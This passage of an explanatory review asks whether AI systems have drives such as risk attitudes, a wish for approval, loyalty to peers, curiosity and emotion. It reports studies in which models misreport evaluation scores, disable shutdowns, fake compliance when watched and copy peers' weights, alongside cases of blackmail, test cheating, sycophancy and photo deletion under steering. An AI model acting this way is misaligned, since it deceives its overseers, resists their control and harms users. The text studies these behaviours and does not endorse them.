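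How Ge and colleagues presented the odds also mattered. They sometimes stated them, for instance a 70 per cent chance of 100 dollars, and sometimes listed 20 or 100 past outcomes instead. With the lists, the leading conversational models moved much further from maximising the average payoff, and the reasoning models usually moved a little, but people moved closer to maximising it. An agent with a settled attitude to risk should treat the two versions alike, except that a list leaves some uncertainty about the odds.

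The estimated parameters also depend on the formula. Using one version of prospect theory, Ge and colleagues estimated a risk parameter of 0.87 for both people and GPT-5.1, where 1 is neutral and lower values mean more aversion. Using another version, they estimated 0.04 from the same human choices, which would make people extremely risk-averse. The two versions fitted about equally well, so comparing a single parameter across studies can be misleading.

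Researchers also disagree about whether prospect theory describes language models' choices. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that the theory often predicted these choices, even those of reasoning models, but that the results depended heavily on the scenario. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that the theory fitted only some models, and that loss aversion was unstable even in those.

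### How training for good behaviour changed one model

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, gave 30 models an imaginary 10 dollars and asked how much they would stake on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The average stake ranged from 0.71 dollars for a Llama 2 model to the full 10 dollars for Baichuan-Vicuna.

The researchers then fine-tuned a small Mistral model on example conversations that showed an assistant being harmless, helpful or honest. The original model staked 6.98 dollars on average. After training on harmlessness alone, it staked exactly 5 dollars in all 100 trials, which looks more like a stock answer than a considered attitude. After training on all three qualities, it staked 1.82 dollars on average, and this version still staked the least when the researchers told the models to love risk.

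Ouyang and colleagues warn that such training could lead to severe underinvestment. The 10-dollar question can't show this, because the bet has an average gain of zero, so a cautious investor should stake nothing. Their test with realistic investments is more convincing. In the version using returns from outside recessions, the original model put 54 per cent of its money into a share index fund and the rest into government bonds, while the fully trained model put 35 per cent into shares.

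The researchers suggest that the training may have rewarded caution in general, even where the examples had nothing to do with risk. But they showed the effect in only one small model, and other training can produce other attitudes. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that fine-tuning could give a model whatever attitude to risk they aimed for.

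### Imitation, recall or disposition?

A language model might avoid a gamble because it is imitating how people write and choose. If so, its choices should change with the kind of person it imitates. When researchers asked the two Qwen3 models to answer as heroin users, k, the rate at which they discounted delayed rewards, rose by a factor of about 1.6. In the human data, k was about twice as high in heroin patients as in the comparison group. Goli and Singh found that GPT-4 was slightly more patient in languages such as German, which can describe the future in the present tense. Some research has found the same of people who speak these languages.

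Models can therefore reproduce differences between people, but they often get the overall level of an attitude wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini demographic details of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing and asked the models to predict those people's choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more risk aversion than the people had shown. Imitation also does little to explain why reasoning models choose so differently from people.

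Text prediction still seems to be a source of bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared models across 32 biases to separate the effects of text prediction, fine-tuning data and random variation in training. It found that the biases originate in text prediction and that fine-tuning then modifies them. Fine-tuning can also strengthen a bias. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that biases including the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, were stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

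A model may also recognise a famous problem and recall the usual answer. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained that it had recognised a classic experiment and estimated where a typical person would switch from the earlier reward to the later one. That explanation may not describe how the model produced its answer. But recall is a serious concern for studies like *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), which gives language models the same questions that were first put to people.

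Ge and colleagues used new gambles that resembled the classic ones, so the models could not simply repeat a published answer, but they might still have recognised the type of problem. If a model had read that people get such problems wrong and what the correct answer is, recognising the problem could even make it look rational. Ross and colleagues also changed the original wording, but acknowledge that they can't rule out that the models had memorised the studies.

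*Mimicry without understanding* tests more directly how readily models copy what they read. The researchers showed GPT-4o and a Qwen model one of three research summaries, which put human loss aversion at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07. They expected the models' own choices to follow the figure they had seen. A model with a settled attitude to losses should choose the same way whichever summary it reads.

There is some evidence that AI models have stable attitudes to risk and delay. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested six models on navigation, medical triage and investment. Most were consistent within each task, and models that were more cautious in one task tended to be more cautious in the others. In *EconEvals*, giving the user any of 36 names hardly affected a model's patience, and differences between models explained 97.9 per cent of the variation, but adding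 a name is a very small change. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse when choosing investments, but the models' preferences shifted between versions of the prompt. Some models may well have a general tendency towards caution whose strength depends on the question. Similarly, Mazeika and colleagues found structure in models' forced choices, though small changes of wording might disturb it.

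If a model has a real disposition, its self-descriptions should match its behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues found some agreement. Models that called themselves risk-loving staked about $1.55 more of their $10 than the others, but both measures were short answers to hypothetical questions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites a study by Han and colleagues in which assigning models different personalities changed how they described their self-control but not the risks they took in a card game. People's self-descriptions are also poor predictors of their behaviour in such games, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a model has no disposition.

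Games in which choices have consequences are a harder test, even if the winnings are imaginary. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players bet on a guess after seeing the odds. People bet much more when the odds improve, but *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models adjusted their bets less, and that Claude bet over 60 per cent of its points throughout. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, found that models took more risks, in ways that resembled problem gambling, when they could choose their own bets or set their own profit targets. Choosing their own bets had this effect even when the maximum bet stayed the same. A model that prefers the certain amount in a single question may therefore still gamble heavily over a series of bets.

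## Could AI systems want approval, status or company?

Any agent whose choices involve delay or risk needs some attitude to them, but it needs an attitude to company only if it deals with others. People care a great deal about company, approval and status. Language models often behave as if they wanted approval, and in some experiments they have broken rules to protect other AI systems. A social drive could explain both behaviours, but so could several other things.

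### The need to belong

*The Need to Belong* (Baumeister and Leary, 1995) argues that people have a drive to form and keep at least a few lasting relationships. Satisfying it takes frequent, pleasant contact with the same few people, in relationships where each cares about the other's welfare. Chatting with a different stranger every day would not be enough, and neither would having a close friend one never sees.

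Baumeister and Leary's "The Need to Belong" sets nine tests for calling a motive fundamental. The motive should operate in almost any circumstances, affect emotions, direct thinking, and do lasting harm when frustrated. It should make people pursue satisfaction and ease off once they have it. It should also occur in everyone, not derive from another motive, influence many kinds of behaviour, and help to explain patterns in fields such as history and economics. Evidence that many people live happily and healthily in isolation would count against the theory that the need to belong is fundamental.

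On one of these tests, belonging looks much like hunger. People with enough relationships should become satiated and put less effort into finding new ones. A new friend should also be able to replace a lost one eventually, although intimacy takes time to build. Baumeister and Leary concluded that the evidence fits both predictions.

Humans may have evolved a need for company because groups shared food, watched for predators and helped to care for children, including orphans. A child who resisted being left alone was more likely to survive, and a lone adult competing with a group for food would usually lose. These advantages depend on how humans live. Our children need years of care, and adults deal repeatedly with the same people, who remember how they behaved and tell others. Most octopuses, by contrast, grow up without parents and live alone, and they solve problems well without any obvious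 need for company.

### Acceptance and status

People also want to think well of themselves. Leary, in *Making Sense of Self-Esteem* (1999), argues that self-esteem is a gauge of how much other people value and accept us. When it drops, we feel bad and try to repair the relationship. This explains why a failure that others know about hurts self-esteem much more than a secret one. It also implies that raising self-esteem directly should achieve little, like pushing up the needle of a fuel gauge. Programmes that aim to raise self-esteem do seem to help people, but Leary points out that they also teach social skills, self-control and the like, which make acceptance more likely.

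Status is different from acceptance. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow, whom Leary cites, thought self-esteem evolved to track dominance, because dominant individuals got more mates and resources. In 2001 Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished dominance from prestige. People defer to a dominant person, such as a village bully, out of fear, but they defer to a prestigious person, such as the village's best hunter, by choice, often because they want to learn from them. Many animals have dominance hierarchies, but prestige matters far more in humans because it depends on learning from others.

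An AI agent without a social drive could still seek either kind of status as an instrumental goal, since most jobs are easier when others obey or trust you.

### How approval becomes a training signal

Developers can't write down a rule that scores every possible answer, so in reinforcement learning they often use a second model, the reward model, whose scores predict which of two answers people will prefer. The usual formula is

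P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives a higher probability to the choices people actually made.

The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them. The scoring therefore has no set point, meaning there is no score at which people have approved enough.

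This method can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model gives a frank answer half the time and a flattering one the other half. If people choose the flattering answer in 55 per cent of comparisons, the reward model learns a gap of about 0.2 in its favour. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by

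e^(gap / β)

Raters chose the flattering answer 55 per cent of the time. The model matches that rate if β is 1, but flatters 88 per cent of the time if β is 0.1.

Sycophancy can arise even when raters don't enjoy flattery, because a rater who can't check a fact may prefer the answer that agrees with what they already believe. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

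In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The few users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

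### Measuring sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews the several kinds of sycophancy that researchers now measure. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether five assistants would agree with users' views, give way on facts and copy users' mistakes. SYCON Bench records how quickly and how often a model changes its position when a user keeps pushing. ELEPHANT measures excessive validation of the image users want to have of themselves. In its tests, models given each side of a moral conflict in turn told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48 per cent of cases.

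Agreement can also come from training that doesn't reward it directly. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper which found that training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. One possible reason is that warm characters in the training text tend to agree with people, so a model that learns to play such a character also learns to agree. If so, the sycophancy is part of the character's style and doesn't depend on the model wanting a good rating.

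### Does a sycophantic model want approval?

If approval were a drive like the need to belong, a model that had received plenty of it should seek less. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a 2025 paper listed in *Pander Score*, offers weak evidence of the opposite. More context may include more approval, but it also gives the model more information about what the user wants to hear, so either could explain the increase. Researchers could separate the two by giving a model the same information about a user with and without several rounds of praise.

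A drive should also appear in different situations. Sycophancy appears in advice, factual questions and arguments, but the approval a model pursues may not be the user's. OpenAI's o3, for example, increasingly followed its grader's preferences as reinforcement learning went on. A person who wants to be liked usually cares about the people they are with, whereas a model that follows an absent grader behaves more like a student who has worked out how an examiner marks.

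People give up money, effort and sometimes their own judgement to win approval. A sycophantic model gives up accuracy, but this is a sacrifice only if the model values accuracy. If training scored flattery higher, the model lost nothing by flattering. A model that used steps it needed for its task to win a compliment would be making a real sacrifice. If it also did this less after several compliments, its motive could reasonably be called a drive.

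Leary's gauge also has no obvious counterpart in a released model. The reward model normally monitors approval only during training, so after release there is no low reading to prompt the model to seek reassurance.

An agent could still want approval as a means to something else. Suppose honest work earns it 1 unit per deal, while cheating earns 6 units once and loses the customer. If each deal leads to another with probability p, honest work earns an average of

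1 / (1 − p)

This is more than 6 when p is above about 0.83. An agent that remembers its customers and expects to meet them again therefore has a reason to keep their good opinion. It would lose that reason on its last deal if nobody else would hear about it. People, by contrast, often care what a stranger thinks of them even when they will never meet again.

### Models that protect other models

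Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether AI models would protect one another without instructions to do so. A model at a fictional company had to evaluate a second model, or manage the files that contained its weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the second model's shutdown. The first model also learned about their past work together, which the records summarised with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The researchers looked for four kinds of misbehaviour:

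| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Misreporting | Raising a failing model's score above the shutdown threshold |
| Tampering | Changing a setting so that the shutdown would not happen |
| Faking compliance | Grading honestly only when people seemed to be watching |
| Copying weights | Moving the other model's weights to a different server |

All eight models protected even uncooperative peers to some extent, and they protected trusted peers more. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. In one case it changed the date on the weight file to make it qualify for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, calling the shutdown "unethical" and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

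*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated some of these tests on five of the models. It found the effect of trust again in most scenarios, but the exact rates are less certain. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter's team then reran its original set-up on Gemini 3 Flash and also got different results, possibly because Google had changed the model. The 99.7 per cent figure may therefore no longer apply.

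The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected people about as much as they protected AI systems. This is strong evidence that these models, at least, have no special loyalty to other AIs.

Potter and colleagues suggest several explanations, including role-play, patterns in the training text, a genuine motive to preserve others, and safety training that taught too broad an idea of harm. The result with human employees fits the last explanation well. A model that has learned not to hurt people may treat any dismissal or deletion as harm, and Claude Haiku's objections seem to fit this pattern.

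The effect of trust looks more social, since people also do more for friends, but a high trust score is also evidence that a colleague does good work. A model might therefore reasonably suspect that one bad test result was a mistake. That could justify questioning the result, though not secretly changing it. A model might also copy the weights because deletion is irreversible. It would help to know whether models also rescue an irreplaceable photo archive from the same server.

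In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected their peers more, though the decline with size was uneven. One might expect the opposite if every capable agent tended to protect its peers. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Confusion doesn't explain all of it, because in 99 per cent of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts with misbehaviour, the model recognised that it was going against its instructions and gave a reason.

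The replication also followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training after text prediction. The sum of its four misbehaviour rates hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. But the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8% while the rate of faking compliance rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, so a developer who tested only for copied weights would have thought the training had worked.

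Having a peer can also make a model more likely to protect itself. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, GPT-4o's self-preservation rate rose from 1 to 43 per cent when it had a peer. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash expressed worry that its peer would "lose its partner". Either the model had some concern for the peer, or the mention of a partner led it to treat the situation as a story about loyalty.

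### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

People sometimes give an answer they know is wrong because everyone else has given it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested this in 12 language models on nine tasks, from comparing lines to logic puzzles. Each model saw seven other participants choose the same wrong answer, and counted as conforming if it switched from its earlier answer to theirs. Sometimes the researchers also told the model which participants belonged to its group. The table compares the results with a 1990 experiment on people by Dominic Abrams and colleagues.

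| Who gave the wrong answer | People who conformed | Models that conformed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with no group label | 32% | 13.3% |
| The subject's own group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Another group | 8% | 7.6% |

The models' figures are averages across three kinds of grouping: AI systems versus humans, one model family versus another, and meaningless teams called Blue and Green. Although the colours carried no information about who was right, conformity fell to 4.2 per cent when the wrong answers came from the other colour. It fell only to 11.8 per cent when they came from humans, a drop that could be due to chance.

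Having an ally affected the models differently from people. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. For the models, an ally from their own group made no real difference when that group was wrong, and an ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4 per cent. If the models had only needed someone else to disagree first, an ally should have reduced their conformity. Instead, they seem to have sided with their own group because of the ally's label.

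Asking the models to reason before answering halved their conformity to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7 per cent, and removed most of the effects of group labels. A tendency that a little reasoning largely removes is more like a shallow habit than a need to belong. The models also had nothing to gain from acceptance, because they would never meet the other participants again.

The closest thing to prestige in the study was a label describing some participants as safety-aligned. The label changed how much the models conformed overall, but they still preferred their own group. This does not show that a model wants prestige, because the models were responding to other participants' credentials and could not earn any themselves.

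Longer interactions may produce stronger effects. Soffer and colleagues cite reports that the agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and came under strong pressure to conform, even to the point of "bravely dying for the collective". An agent that sacrifices itself for its group does not seem to be showing a drive for self-preservation. But the agents' language resembles much science fiction, and they were cooperating on a task that made loyalty useful.

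### Agents built to need company

A designer can give an agent a social drive that runs low and recovers. MicroPsi has several such needs, and Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, used the same underlying theory to study groups. Their simulated agents needed food, freedom from pain, certainty, competence and affiliation. The strength of each need was

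weight × (set point − current level)

or zero if the level was above the set point. Energy had a weight of 2 and affiliation a weight of 1. If an agent is 0.6 short of affiliation and 0.2 short of energy, the strengths are 0.6 and 0.4, so it will look for company first if both plans offer equal satisfaction and an equal chance of success. Once it is 0.4 short of energy, that need rises to 0.8 and it will look for food.

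Each agent also kept a score from −1 to 1 for every other agent it knew. Sharing information, giving food and healing injuries raised the score and helped fill the affiliation tank. Attacking a friend drained the tank much more than attacking an enemy.

With a single group, the agents formed pairs. Two friends exchanged information near a food source until one became hungry, and the other followed it to the food. A third agent trying to join might be rejected repeatedly, lose certainty and competence, and eventually attack. Volkmer and Alsabah interpret this as a mixture of frustration and envy, though nobody had programmed either emotion.

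After a hostile group was added, most fighting was between the groups, and relationships within each group grew stronger. The agents had to move more to find food and avoid enemies, which broke up the pairs and brought them into contact with more of their own group. In four of the nine runs, agents interacted socially across group lines, usually after a lonely agent met an enemy when no other agents were nearby. Such friendships were more common when the initial hostility was milder.

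These agents have a social drive, since it satiates, returns and competes with hunger. They are weaker evidence about how such drives arise, because the designers supplied the hostility, the rewards for helping and every available action, and chose several settings by trial and error. The pairs and the effect of moving around are more informative because the designers did not specify them.

### Evolving a concern for others

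A concern for others can also evolve under the right conditions. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) extended the search for useful rewards from single learners to groups of five. In the game Cleanup, players earned a point for each apple they collected but nothing for cleaning a polluted water supply, and apples stopped growing if nobody cleaned it. In Harvest, apples grew back only if players left others nearby, so a greedy group soon destroyed its food supply.

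Each agent's reward was its own apples plus a social reward, which a small neural network calculated from what all five players had recently received. An apple's weight in this calculation shrank by 2.5 per cent per step, so it halved in about 27 steps. The agents learned during each game, while the settings of the social reward evolved more slowly across many games.

Selfishness is hard to remove, even when cooperation benefits everyone. Suppose a player who cleans gives up 10 apples but produces 5 for each of the five players. If everyone cleans, each player ends up with 15. If one player stops, the other four produce 20 apples for each player. The idler keeps all 20, while each cleaner is left with 10. An idler always ends up with more than the cleaners in the same group, even though everyone does better when all of them clean than when none do.

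When agents met at random and each evolved its own social reward, they did no better at the game Cleanup than agents without social rewards, which ended up with no apples. Cooperation appeared when the researchers grouped cooperative agents together. It also appeared in random groups when all five players shared one social reward function and the researchers selected that function by the group's total score. The agents' other settings still evolved according to individual success.

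The two games favoured different motives. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, they seemed to need a more complicated rule, perhaps because they also had to stop others from taking too much. Wang and colleagues assumed that every agent knew exactly what the others had received, whereas animals have to rely on signals such as smiles, which others can fake.

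Developers who scored teams of AI agents on their joint results would create a similar pressure. The agents might come to value one another's success, as the players in Cleanup did. They would have no comparable reason to value the success of people outside the team unless their score also depended on it.

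## Would any capable agent have curiosity and emotions?

Almost any agent can choose better when it knows more, so curiosity seems likely to appear in more kinds of agents than a need for company. The case for emotions is less clear. Some researchers think a fully intelligent agent must have them, while others regard them as side effects of mechanisms that such an agent needs for other reasons.

### What free information is worth

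In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, and that it raises it if the agent might choose better as a result. Suppose an agent can have 0.5 for certain or a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both options average 0.5. If the agent can learn the gamble's outcome first, it will gamble when that pays 1 and take the certain 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. It should therefore pay up to 0.25 to find out.

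In general, if a is the option the agent picks, U its utility and e what it might learn, then

E[maxₐ E(U | a, e)] ≥ maxₐ E(U | a)

The left side is the average result of learning first and then choosing. It can't be smaller than the right side, because an informed agent can always do what it would have done without the information.

Unreliable information is worth less. A tip that is right 80 per cent of the time raises the average only from 0.5 to 0.65, so the agent should give up at most 0.15 for it. If the certain option gave 1, even a perfect tip would have no value, because the agent would never gamble.

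The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and that learning doesn't change its options. The second assumption can fail. For example, two farmers might agree to share their harvests in case one crop fails. If both find out before signing whose crop will fail, the luckier one may refuse, so both could have reason to avoid the news.

Good's theorem implies that nearly every agent has an instrumental reason to seek useful information. For example, an agent that wants a high score has a reason to find out how the scoring works. METR thinks the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were trying to do this. But an agent no longer has this reason when no decision depends on the answer. A delivery robot that knows the fastest route has no such reason to wonder where the other streets lead, unless its route might close.

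### Curiosity as a reward

In 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles made of hooks, pins and hasps. The monkeys took them apart repeatedly and got better at it without receiving food, so exploring seems to have been rewarding in itself.

Designers can give an artificial agent a similar reward. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded an agent for failing to predict the consequences of its actions, which encouraged it to try things it didn't yet understand. In the video game Super Mario Bros., their agent learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level without any reward from the game. Curiosity may have given it a reason to survive, because dying sent it back to the start, which it could already predict.

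This reward has a well-known flaw because an agent can never learn to predict random noise. Pathak's team partly avoided the problem by making the agent predict only the features of a scene that helped it work out which action it had taken, so it could ignore leaves moving in the wind. But in 2018 Yuri Burda, Pathak and others put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel to a random picture. Because the agent controlled when the noise changed, the filter no longer helped, and the agent learned its way through the maze much more slowly.

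Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in 1991 to fix this by rewarding the agent for improving its predictions. The made-up numbers below compare the two rewards.

| Visit | Error in the maze | Error at the television | Improvement in the maze | Improvement at the television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for errors prefers the television from the second visit onwards and never tires of it, while an agent rewarded for improvement prefers the maze until it has little left to learn there. This second kind of curiosity is therefore satisfied one subject at a time. It is harder to build than it looks from the table, because real errors vary by chance and the agent may mistake a lucky run for progress.

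### When an agent needs curiosity built in

To use Good's theorem, an agent has to work out which of its future decisions a piece of information might improve. This quickly becomes impractical, because even 20 facts give it more than a million different sets of facts to choose from, and it may not know yet what decisions it will face. An agent with a built-in reward for learning can skip this calculation, because it is rewarded for whatever it learns.

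A reward for novelty helps most when an agent has little foresight, does not know its future tasks and rarely gets useful feedback. This was true of the simulated bird that needed the reward to find worms, and it is true of human infants. Language models don't need the reward when learning to predict text, because their developers choose the text they are trained on.

Built-in curiosity can also persist when it does harm. A robot that tidies a laboratory might open a sealed container just because it can't predict what is inside. An agent with only Good's kind of interest would first weigh the danger against how useful it would be to know the contents.

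### Simon's argument for interrupts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made an influential case in 1967 that a thinking machine would need something like emotion. He was replying to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had argued that human thought, unlike a computer program, is closely connected with feelings and serves many motives at once.

Simon noted that people have many goals but can attend to very few at a time. They can manage by working on one goal until the result is good enough or they run out of time or patience. But some needs can't wait, so a background process has to detect them and interrupt the current work. Simon identified emotion with this interruption, and thought its triggers included bodily needs, memories that arouse anxiety, and sudden events such as loud noises.

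Suppose a robot must watch for 20 dangers, each of which takes a second to check, and has to respond to a fire within ten seconds. Checking every danger in turn takes 20 seconds, so the robot could notice the fire too late even if it did no other work. A smoke detector that runs constantly and interrupts the robot would alert it in time and let it do other work until then.

This is a strong argument for interrupts, and faster hardware only partly removes the need for them. An agent could use separate processors to plan and to watch for fire, but if it has one pair of hands, something still has to decide when they should drop the laundry. The argument supports emotion less strongly, because an ordinary computer interrupts what it is doing whenever someone presses a key, and people don't consider that fear.

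### Does intelligence require emotion?

Sloman, whose H-CogAff architecture includes an alarm mechanism of this kind, made a similar argument with Monica Croucher in 1981. They claimed that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that inevitably made emotional states possible. Many readers took this to mean that intelligence requires emotions. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, replied that a mechanism can be necessary even if some of the states it produces are not. Similarly, a car needs brakes, which make some kinds of skid possible, but it doesn't need to skid.

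Sloman makes the same objection to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who based his argument on patients with frontal lobe damage. The damage impairs both their emotions and their intelligence, but this could be because both depend on the same mechanism.

He also thinks the dispute depends on the ambiguity of the word "emotion". If it covers every goal and preference, an intelligent agent needs emotions, since it would otherwise have no reason to do anything. But the claim that such an agent needs emotions is false if the word means a state in which one part of the mind disrupts another, because these states often get in the way of sensible decisions.

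Three IBM researchers had already disputed his earlier statements of this view. Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, argued that a human-like mind needs an emotion mechanism as one of its components, and gave it four jobs:

- coordinating the different layers of the mind
- responding flexibly to new situations
- learning what things mean from experience
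- acquiring new goals and acting on them

Without such a mechanism, they argued, designers would have to anticipate every conflict between processes and specify a response to each. They also cited evidence that good moods improve problem-solving and learning, an effect that alarms and conflicts over resources don't explain well.

The evidence about moods counts against the view that human emotion is only interruption, but it doesn't show that a differently built mind would need moods to solve problems. The four jobs are more general, but a designer could divide them among several mechanisms that nobody would call emotional. Alvarado and colleagues answer that renaming a mechanism wouldn't change what it does. That is true, but it brings their claim close to the broad sense of "emotion" that Sloman considers trivial. Their warning to designers against ignoring biology was better supported,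 since in 2002 the only complete intelligent systems were living organisms.

### Emotion vectors in a language model

Training seems to have given language models something with a few of the effects of an emotion mechanism, though developers did not design one. As a model processes text, its internal activity at each point is a long list of numbers. Researchers can average this activity over many stories about fear, then subtract the average for stories about all emotions. The result, called an emotion vector, lets them measure how active the model's representation of fear is. They can also add the vector to the model's activity while it runs, which they call steering.

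*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These vectors respond to meaning as well as emotional language. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose approached dangerous levels, with the rest of the message unchanged.

The researchers then had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, as used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time,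 it would then choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

Steering also changed how often the model attempted blackmail. In tests described in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early, unreleased version of the model attempted blackmail 22 per cent of the time in scenarios like the one with the executive's affair. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. A moderate amount of "angry" also raised it, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

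When the model faced programming tests that it could not pass honestly, the "desperate" vector became more active with each failure and less active once a cheat worked. Steering with this vector made cheating more common, sometimes without any sign of emotion in what the model wrote.

The rise after repeated failures resembles the loss of patience that makes Simon's agent give up on a goal. But the model probably learned this pattern from text in which desperate people cut corners, so it is poor evidence that every capable agent would develop it. A better test would be to look for similar patterns in agents that never learned from human writing.

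The vectors also don't persist the way human moods do. They mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words, including the emotion of a character in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that represented the assistant's own mood, though the model can recover something similar from earlier parts of the conversation. They argue that the vectors are not mere role-play with no practical importance, because the assistant is itself a character and the vectors affect what it does.

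### Two buttons and an induced pain-like state

The revised version of *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), released in October 2026, concludes that the AI models it studied were not choosing harm for the sake of relief. In September, the news site New Atlas had covered the research in *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away* (McRae, 2026), which claimed that a handful of models will harm a user if doing so ends their pain.

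The researchers found a "pain" vector in each of 25 models by comparing sentences about five kinds of pain, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure, with sentences about other things, such as fear and harmless bodily sensations. When steered with this vector, the models responded even to neutral prompts with statements about worthlessness and failure, but hardly ever about physical pain.

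They then offered three Qwen 2.5 models a choice of two buttons, after fine-tuning the models to stop answering that an AI doesn't feel pain. In some trials, pressing the relief button switched off the steering. The table gives the first choices of the middle-sized model, which has 32 billion weights. "Random" means steering with a random vector of the same size.

| Button, and the alternative | No steering | Random | Pain |
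|---|---|---|---|
| Relieves the model's pain, or does nothing | 86% | 81% | 56% |
| Relieves its pain but deletes the photos of the user's children, or does nothing | 0–4% | 15% | 55% |
| Deletes the photos, or does nothing | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Deletes the photos, or turns on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 83% |

The second row alone would support the headline, but the other rows count against it. Steering made the model less likely to press a button that offered relief at no cost, and it deleted the photos more often when the button did not mention relief. It also chose 88 per cent of the time to delete its own weights instead of turning on a lamp.

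The two larger models pressed the same harmful button again in 88 to 97 per cent of trials when the steering had continued after the first press, but in only 24 to 72 per cent when that press had stopped it. This looked like relief-seeking, but the middle-sized model showed almost as large a difference with a random vector, so it was responding to whether any steering was on.

Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the vector disrupts the model's usual avoidance of harm. They compare this to animals that stop trying to escape from pain they can't control, but other interpretations are possible. When they asked the steered model which button was better and which was worse, it named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52 per cent of prompts. The steering may simply have drawn it towards the most distressing words available. It still answered factual questions as accurately as before,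 so general confusion doesn't explain the result.

The effect appeared only within a narrow range of steering strengths, and the researchers tested only one model family. Without steering, the model never deleted the photos in 560 choices made after conversations in which users insulted or manipulated it. The special fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause the effect, however. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) repeated the choice between the photos and the lamp with and without the fine-tuning. The model deleted the photos in 80 to 83 per cent of trials when steered with pain, compared with 16 to 29 per cent when steered with sadness.

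### Removing a negative state

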